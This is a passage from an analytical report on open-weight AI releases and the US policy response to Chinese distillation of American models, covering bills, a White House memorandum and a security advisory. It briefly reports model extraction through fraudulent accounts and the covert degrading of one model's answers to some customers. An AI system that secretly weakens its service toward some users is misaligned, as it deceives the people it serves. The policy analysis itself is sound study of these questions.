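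Neither Beam nor Muse Spark Open matches the best Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of computer tasks done by typing commands. Reflection is competing instead on the cost of a finished task. It says Beam needs far fewer tokens than other models of its size, which can matter more than the price per token. For example, a task that takes 60,000 tokens on a model priced at $2 per million costs 12 cents, while the same task costs 6 cents on a model priced at $3 per million that needs only 20,000.

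Reflection may not need to match the Chinese models to find customers. Lambert has repeatedly found that people adopt Western open models far more than Chinese ones of similar size and ability, even when the Chinese ones come out first. Forlini (2026) reported in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* that the company already had deals with several US government agencies, as well as agreements for computing power worth billions of dollars.

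Nvidia's support goes beyond this investment. LeMagIT's *Beam* (2026) credits Reflection's advantage partly to a technical partnership with the chipmaker. Nvidia also publishes its own Nemotron models, and in 2025 it promised $77 million in support for open models at the Allen Institute for AI. It has a commercial interest in open models because the thousands of businesses that might run one themselves would mostly buy or rent Nvidia chips, whereas Google and several other large developers design their own. Nvidia would gain from successful open models even if nobody had leaked or distilled a closed one.

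The American companies Reflection, Meta and OpenAI all presented their open models as answers to Chinese ones, and none said they were publishing in response to theft. Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Reflection Unveils Open AI Model, Taking on China* (2026) also described Reflection's model, Beam, as a challenge to Chinese models.

### Weighing the explanations

*API revenue* best explains which models stay closed. OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Alibaba have all withheld the models that customers would pay most for and published others. It also explains why Meta became less open as it prepared to sell access to its models. Meta had argued for years that it could publish Llama because it did not sell such access. API revenue explains DeepSeek's decision less well, since DeepSeek sold API access to R1 while giving the weights away.

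*Competition* explains most decisions to publish. A developer that trails its rivals has less revenue to lose and needs attention more, which fits Meta in 2023, xAI in 2024 and Reflection in 2026. OpenAI led the market for hosted models in 2025, but it trailed in open models because it had no recent one. Competition can also favour secrecy, as in Zuckerberg's remark about helping competitors, so predicting a developer's choice also requires knowing its position in the market.

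Training cost only partly explains decisions to publish or withhold weights. 凤凰网's *6500字“檄文”杀入AI圈，万亿科技巨头要改游戏规则* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that spending on AI infrastructure had cut Meta's free cash flow by 91%. This gave Meta a strong reason to want revenue from AI, yet it published Muse Spark Open within three months. Moonshot published Kimi K3, which is more than three times as large, with far less money. High costs may better explain the new licences, which give small users the weights for free and charge big ones.

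*Safety* has affected when and in what form developers publish. Safety concerns delayed gpt-oss by a few weeks and led Meta to train Muse Spark Open further. They could still block a release at Meta, where Zuckerberg has given the independent directors the power to approve safety criteria and check each model against them. But Meta withheld the first Muse Spark in April without citing danger, then published a later version in October. If safety had been the main reason, one would expect Meta to have published the first version and withheld the later one, unless it needed the time to develop better safeguards.

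Unauthorised copying explains very little about why developers withhold weights. The developers that suffered most from it did not become more closed. Meta published more after the LLaMA leak, and OpenAI published gpt-oss months after it began investigating DeepSeek. Anthropic, which has reported the largest copying campaigns, had never published Claude's weights. Withholding weights would also not have stopped distillation.

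Copying could make developers more willing to publish older models. Suppose a model earns $50 million a month until rivals match it, and almost nothing afterwards. Publishing the weights at launch would cost the developer $600 million in revenue if rivals would otherwise need twelve months to catch up, but only $150 million if copying would let them do it in three. After those three months, publishing would cost almost nothing. The developer would therefore guard its newest model closely and release the previous one sooner. Meta and xAI have published models after replacing them, but neither has given this as its reason.

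## Government responses

No American law has required a developer to publish a model's weights or to withhold them. Since 2023 the US government has studied open weights, drawn up and abandoned an export rule for closed weights, and encouraged American companies to publish more. It became much more active on distillation in April 2026, two months after Anthropic first accused Chinese companies of copying Claude. By early December it had issued warnings and advice, but the bills that would punish copiers had not become law.

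### Policy on weights

President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to study models whose weights are widely available. It cited the removal of safeguards as an example of the risk. It also required developers of the largest models to report who held the weights and how they protected them. LLaMA had leaked almost eight months earlier, and two senators had complained to Meta about the leak, but the order did not mention it. The leak may have helped put open weights on the agenda, but Llama 2, which Meta had published deliberately that July, raised the same questions.

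In a July 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, recommended against restricting the publication of weights for the time being. It wanted the government to collect evidence so that it could act if the risks grew. Its main test was the added risk of open weights compared with closed models and other existing technology. How the weights became public hardly matters for this test, because a criminal can do the same things with a leaked model as with a published one.

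In January 2025, the Biden administration issued an export rule to limit how many advanced chips each country could buy. It was also the first American rule to control the export of model weights. A company would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The rule exempted published weights, so a developer could have released a model openly without a licence even if it needed one to send the same weights privately to a foreign data centre. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one.

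The threshold was well above the largest open models of the time. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, the total is

$$6 \times (405 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

or less than two-fifths of the limit. Officials wanted to keep stronger future models from adversaries who might steal or divert them, and they did not rely on a past leak. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. It objected to the burden on companies and to the way the rule ranked friendly countries.

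The new administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, favoured openness more strongly. Its entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, *2025 AI Action Plan*, lists support for open-source AI among the plan's aims. The plan left each developer to decide what to publish, but argued that American open models had strategic value because they could become a worldwide standard. DeepSeek had published R1 six months earlier, and competition from China explains this argument far better than any leak does.

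In May 2024 a bipartisan group in Congress introduced the ENFORCE Act, which would have let the Commerce Department restrict exports of AI systems, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Bipartisan Coalition Introduces Monumental Bill Giving Admin Authority to Export Control*. Another bill, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, was meant to protect American AI from espionage. Its sponsors, quoted in *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation*, spoke of theft by China but did not mention researchers who share files. None of these American policies was based on a known leak.

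The European Union has come closest to citing leaks as a reason for a rule. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and the hardware they run on. The Act's preamble lists accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft among the risks developers should consider. EU legislators negotiated the text in the year LLaMA leaked, so the leak may have influenced the wording, but the preamble mentions no specific incident. A voluntary code of practice adds more specific security measures, but exempts models less capable than one already available for download. The EU does not appear to have adopted any measure against unauthorised distillation, and its security rules would not prevent it.

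### The White House memorandum

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent government departments a memorandum on "adversarial distillation", known as NSTM-4. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) lists four commitments. The government would:

- tell American AI companies what it knew about the people behind distillation campaigns and their tactics
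- help companies coordinate their defences
- work with industry on best practices for detecting and stopping such campaigns
- explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable

The memorandum places no duty on any company and punishes nobody. Its word "explore" could mean imposing sanctions or doing nothing. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), asked the White House to state which legal powers it meant to use against distillers.

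Defense One (2026) pointed out that Kratsios did not name the accused companies. He also did not credit the American companies that had complained. But Anthropic had reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in February, and Kratsios described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" (quoted in Asia Times). The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had named. The government may also have had its own intelligence, but Anthropic's disclosure very probably shaped the list.

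Kratsios wrote that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but could do about as well on some benchmarks at much lower cost. He also accepted that legitimate distillation is an essential part of AI development. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes his claim that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the new models. This claim is less careful than his description of performance, since a distilled model that lacks the original's safeguards may never have acquired them.

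Some of the cooperation Kratsios promised had already begun. Bloomberg reported in early April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum. Kratsios also presented his plans as consistent with the AI Action Plan, which had called for a centre where companies and the government could share information about threats. The accusations therefore hastened work on information sharing. His promise to hold foreign distillers accountable was new, so the verdict for that part is *changed*.

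Competition law still limits what the companies can tell one another. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that rivals may worry that exchanging information about customers breaks antitrust rules, even if a court would probably allow the exchange. The article recommends official guidance like a 2014 statement that reassured companies about sharing information on cyberattacks. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks later submitted an amendment on the subject to the annual defence bill, but the Congressional Record does not show that the Senate adopted it.

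If three companies sell most of the best models and share lists of suspicious accounts, a customer whom one of them wrongly suspects could lose access to all three. An antitrust exemption that only let companies share technical signs of fraud would carry less of this risk than one that let them agree on whom to serve.

### A bill against model extraction

U.S. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced a stronger measure, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), on 15 April, eight days before the memorandum. The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The definition applies only if the copier also evaded access controls, used fraudulent or unauthorised credentials, or broke terms that specifically forbid training on the model's outputs.

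The third condition would give legal force to clauses against building competing models, which courts have never enforced. Under the bill as introduced, a foreign company that broke such a clause could be put on a public list of attackers and face sanctions, without anyone first suing it for breach of contract. Because developers write the terms, they would also decide part of what counts as an attack.

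Officials could infer a copier's purpose from the circumstances, including:

- the volume, pattern and timing of the requests
- their concentration on particular skills
- the coordinated use of many accounts
- a match with another model's development schedule

These are much the same clues Anthropic described in February, when it compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with MiniMax's product plans. The bill does not name any company, so Anthropic's influence on it is an inference, though a strong one. Its sponsors could also draw on the work of the House committee on China, which Moolenaar chairs and which had issued its own report on the theft of AI models that month.

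If the bill became law, the government would have to do the following:

| Deadline after enactment | Required step |
|---|---|
| 180 days | Identify foreign companies that have carried out extraction attacks, and resellers that provide fraudulent accounts |
| 210 days | Report the findings to Congress, with yearly updates for three years |
| 210 days | Publish advice on detecting and preventing attacks |
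| 210 days | Vote on whether to add certain attackers and resellers to the Entity List |

The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, software or technology, and the government usually refuses one. Officials would have to vote on whether to add organisations to the list, but could decide against listing any. The president could also freeze a company's property in the United States, but would not have to. Just Security argues that this discretion gives the president bargaining power, because he could offer not to impose a penalty if a company stopped copying. A mandatory penalty would remove that option. But discretion also lets a president avoid a confrontation indefinitely.

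Read literally, the bill as introduced requires the vote only for attacks that happen after officials finish their first assessment. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and officials used all the time allowed, the assessment would be due on 30 June and the vote on 30 July, so the vote would cover only one month of attacks. It would not cover the campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026, although the president could still impose sanctions for them. The bill therefore serves more to warn against future copying than to punish past copying.

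It protects only closed models owned by Americans, so training on the outputs of gpt-oss or Muse Spark Open could not be an extraction attack. It also doesn't target Americans who copy models, so Stanford could repeat the Alpaca experiment without risking a place on the list. A Canadian university might run that risk, because any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack counts as an "entity of concern", and the definition sets no minimum number of requests. The State Department seems very unlikely to list a Canadian doctoral student for collecting 52,000 examples, but a threshold or an exception for published research would remove the doubt.

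The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 on 22 April, according to IAPS. In June, Huizenga proposed adding the bill's full text to a larger House bill, probably the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). There is no sign that the proposal succeeded. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the original bill.

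A milder proposal followed in October. Under a bipartisan bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would advise companies on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). One sponsor told Johnson that staying ahead was "incredibly expensive" for American developers and that distillation rewarded stealing over innovation.

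### China's position and the Chengdu talks

China rejected the memorandum within a day. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American claims groundless and a smear on the achievements of China's AI industry. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "unjustified suppression" and said that China took intellectual property seriously. Both statements appear in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026), and neither addressed the specific charge about fake accounts.

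An essay from Fudan University in Shanghai gave a fuller argument in May. It accused the United States of a double standard, because nobody had called researchers at Stanford and Berkeley thieves for training Alpaca and Vicuna on OpenAI's outputs. It also claimed that American companies distil Chinese models, citing Composer 2, a programming model from the American company Anysphere. In March, developers had noticed an internal name that revealed the model's origin, and Anysphere admitted building it on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

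The comparison with Alpaca is fair with regard to OpenAI's terms, but the Stanford team bought its examples openly and published its method. The comparison with Composer 2 is weaker because Anysphere further trained weights that Moonshot had published, which is not distillation and requires no fake accounts. The Composer 2 case does show that American companies also depend on Chinese work and can be slow to acknowledge it.

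The Fudan essay also predicts that American measures could cause a short-term shortage of high-quality synthetic data and raise the cost of the last stages of training, before pushing Chinese developers to innovate more. If so, those developers must now be getting useful data from American models. This is compatible with the essay's main claim that distillation cannot replace advances in architecture and engineering, and it is close to what the people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters.

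American and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu in July. Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that collecting American models' outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft, three people familiar with the talks told Reuters in a report carried by AsiaOne. The Chinese side defended distillation and made no concrete promises. It is not known which companies' evidence, if any, the Americans presented.

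The two governments may have agreed more than their public statements suggest, since both accept ordinary distillation and the Chinese officials said they were open to acting against theft. But they had no agreed test for distinguishing ordinary distillation from theft. An agreement covering only the use of stolen payment cards and false identities might be easier to reach, because that is fraud regardless of how the model's answers are used. It would not settle whether a Chinese company may train on answers it bought honestly.

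### The September advisory

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published the government's most detailed accusation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also wrote that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it.

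The advisory recommends, but does not require, that American AI companies watch for unusual accounts and patterns of use, share information with one another and with cloud providers, and "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. The third recommendation is awkward because Anthropic had apologised three months earlier for secretly weakening Claude Fable 5's answers to some AI developers. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would have the same complaint as those developers.

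The agencies cite no company's disclosure in their accusations against DeepSeek and Moonshot. They probably relied partly on American developers' records, since the developers run the models, but they seem to have had other information too. For example, Anthropic has not publicly accused StepFun, and the advisory lists Gemini and Grok models as well as Claude and GPT. The advisory therefore does more than repeat Anthropic's claims, though outsiders cannot check its evidence either.

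Some details are hard to accept as written. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but at least eight of them came out after DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, so DeepSeek could not have used either by mid-2025. For some of the models, the agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released later. But the list is poor evidence that the original R1, the model that alarmed American investors, owed its abilities to distillation.

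The agencies also list OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled. OpenAI had published that model under a licence that does not forbid training on its outputs, so distilling it would have been legitimate. The agencies call DeepSeek's claim to have trained V3 for about $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had explained that the figure covered only the final training run.

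The accusation about Kimi K3 matters more. The agencies stated that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Claude Fable 5 data to train K3, which is the US government's clearest claim that one particular model was trained on data from another. Kratsios had made a similar accusation in July without presenting evidence. The agencies do not say how they know what Moonshot did with the data, and account records cannot show this.

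Their claim that distillation is the "core" of Chinese development is even weaker. They infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but neither shows how much a model improved. Earlier in 2026, Just Security, which favours sanctions, conceded that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular Chinese developer.

In a joint report on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China concluded that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. Their seven-month inquiry included classified briefings and documents from companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash, but the committees also drew on the September advisory and consulted American developers. The company disclosures, the advisory and the committees' report are therefore not independent evidence for the same claim.

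### Restrictions on Chinese models and chips

Several other measures came up in the same debate, though most of them would not stop anyone from copying an American model.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | Bar federal agencies from using or buying AI models from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on them | Introduced on 1 October 2026; no vote reported |
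| Section 1651 of the Senate defence bill | Bar the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese companies, and models derived from them | Approved in committee; Congress was still reconciling two defence bills in October |
| Entity List action over distillation | Require licences for exports to the accused companies | None by mid-October; campaigners were still asking for it in mid-November |
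| Disclosure by American companies | Make companies state publicly that they use Chinese models | Under discussion in November |
| Commerce rule on overseas computing power | Restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips outside China | In force since 19 November |

According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), the FIREWALL Act would give the White House budget office 60 days to write the rules, and agencies would then have to remove the banned Chinese models from their systems. An American company whose product runs on a Chinese model could no longer sell that product to the federal government.

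Section 1651 extends an existing policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains that the previous year's defence act already barred the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek and High Flyer, the hedge fund behind it. The new list has ten companies: DeepSeek, Baidu, Zhipu, Moonshot, 01.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Xiaomi. It includes five that the September advisory does not accuse (Baidu, 01.ai, Tencent, Huawei and Xiaomi) and omits StepFun, which the advisory does accuse. This suggests that the senators were more concerned about reliance on Chinese suppliers than about punishing distillation.

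The section also covers "derivative models", whose weights, parameters or training outputs come substantially from a listed company's model through fine-tuning, distillation, quantisation or merging. This is meant to stop anyone from renaming a Chinese model and selling it to the Pentagon. A version of Qwen compressed to run on a laptop would clearly be covered, and Composer 2 probably would be too.

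The definition is much harder to apply to distilled models. DeepSeek's licence lets anyone train on R1's answers. Suppose an American start-up builds its own model using a million training examples, of which 20,000, or 2%, came from R1. If most of the model's ability in difficult mathematics came from those examples, an official could reasonably argue either way about whether it is "substantially" derived from R1. If the start-up bought its data from a supplier, it might not know how much came from R1. Officials would then face the same problem as American developers who try to prove that a Chinese company copied them.

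The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its version of the defence bill on 15 June, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). The full House had passed its own version by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the Senate committee's text. The two chambers were working to reconcile their versions that month, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Section 1651 could still change or be dropped before a final bill reaches the president.

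Adding companies to the Entity List would be a more direct response to distillation, but its effect is uncertain. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, before anyone had publicly accused a Chinese company of large-scale distillation. If Anthropic is right, the listing did not stop Zhipu from collecting Claude's answers in the summer of 2026. A listing makes it harder to buy American chips and software legally. It does little more to stop a company that already uses false identities to get around a seller's rules, unless it also deters the resellers and cloud providers that carry the traffic.

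Reuters reported in November that the Treasury and Kratsios's office had discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026)). The requirement would apply to Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Administration officials hoped this would discourage the use of Chinese AI without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

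The US government has imposed binding restrictions on access to computing power. On 16 November, two days before a summit in Shenzhen at which Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet, it announced new restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The policy is much older than the dispute over distillation, since the United States first imposed broad limits on chip exports to China in October 2022. The argument for extending the restrictions to overseas data centres did not depend on distillation either. When Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Moolenaar proposed the Cloud Security Act in June, they argued that China could rent the chips it was not allowed to buy (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole*, 2026).

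Distillation gave supporters of these controls another argument. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported in July that Anthropic was urging tighter export controls because Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, used the chip controls to argue for H.R. 8283, saying that distillation let China get around them. In a statement from the House Select Committee on China, Moolenaar mentioned modernising export controls and restricting distillation in the same sentence. The distillation accusations at most *justified* the chip rule, but NSTM-4, H.R. 8283 and the advisory would have had nothing to address without them.

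### Arguments against intervention

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, thinks companies may be able to handle much of the problem themselves. In January 2025 he said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. After Anthropic announced its new defences in October 2026, he suggested that such measures could reduce the need for the government to intervene in open models. CTB with Zhou Zhou paraphrases the later remarks and notes that they were not official policy.

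Some evidence supports him. If Anthropic's figures are right, its defences cut the extraction of reasoning by 90 to 99% within weeks, while Congress had passed no bill on the subject in seven months. Companies can also change a technical defence as soon as copiers get around it. But copiers can move to a less protected teacher model, as Moonshot reportedly did, and Anthropic itself has asked other American developers and cloud platforms to adopt similar defences. Just Security adds that private defences cannot change the incentives, because a copier who fails loses little and can try again.

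A government can use penalties to discourage unauthorised distillation, but it has to find the right people to punish. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told O'Brien that separating unauthorised distillation from ordinary requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". He thought the government could help most by getting the AI companies to work together. In April he also doubted that Trump would want to upset Xi before a planned visit to Beijing. That may help to explain why the US government has named companies without penalising them.

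Sanctions could also harm people who have copied nothing. Industry groups have complained that H.R. 8283 would burden cloud providers, which would have to screen their customers more closely. An article in Just Security accepts this and adds that if the president froze the property of a company such as Alibaba or Moonshot, American firms that had built products on its open weights might not know whether they could keep using them. The licence would still permit it, but dealings with a sanctioned company can be illegal regardless. The article recommends exemptions and time to adjust.

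A ban on federal use of Chinese models would also affect researchers. Much academic work on language models uses Qwen and DeepSeek weights because they are free and among the best available, and studying how a model reasons requires access to its weights. The ban would not necessarily apply to university laboratories, but those that depend on federal contracts might avoid Chinese models to be safe. None of the bills is law yet, so these effects are hypothetical.

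Software companies are worried enough to lobby against restrictions. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that businesses in many industries benefit from them and that the models lower the cost of AI (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The group's members have an interest in cheap models, as do most of the people who use them.

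Even the strongest critics of Chinese models in Congress do not want fewer open weights in general. The House committees described Zhipu's latest model as dangerously good at hacking and warned that anyone can strip its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The same would be true of an equally capable American model. Yet their first recommendation was to "build the American alternative", because they found that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete on price and performance. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes another bill, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.
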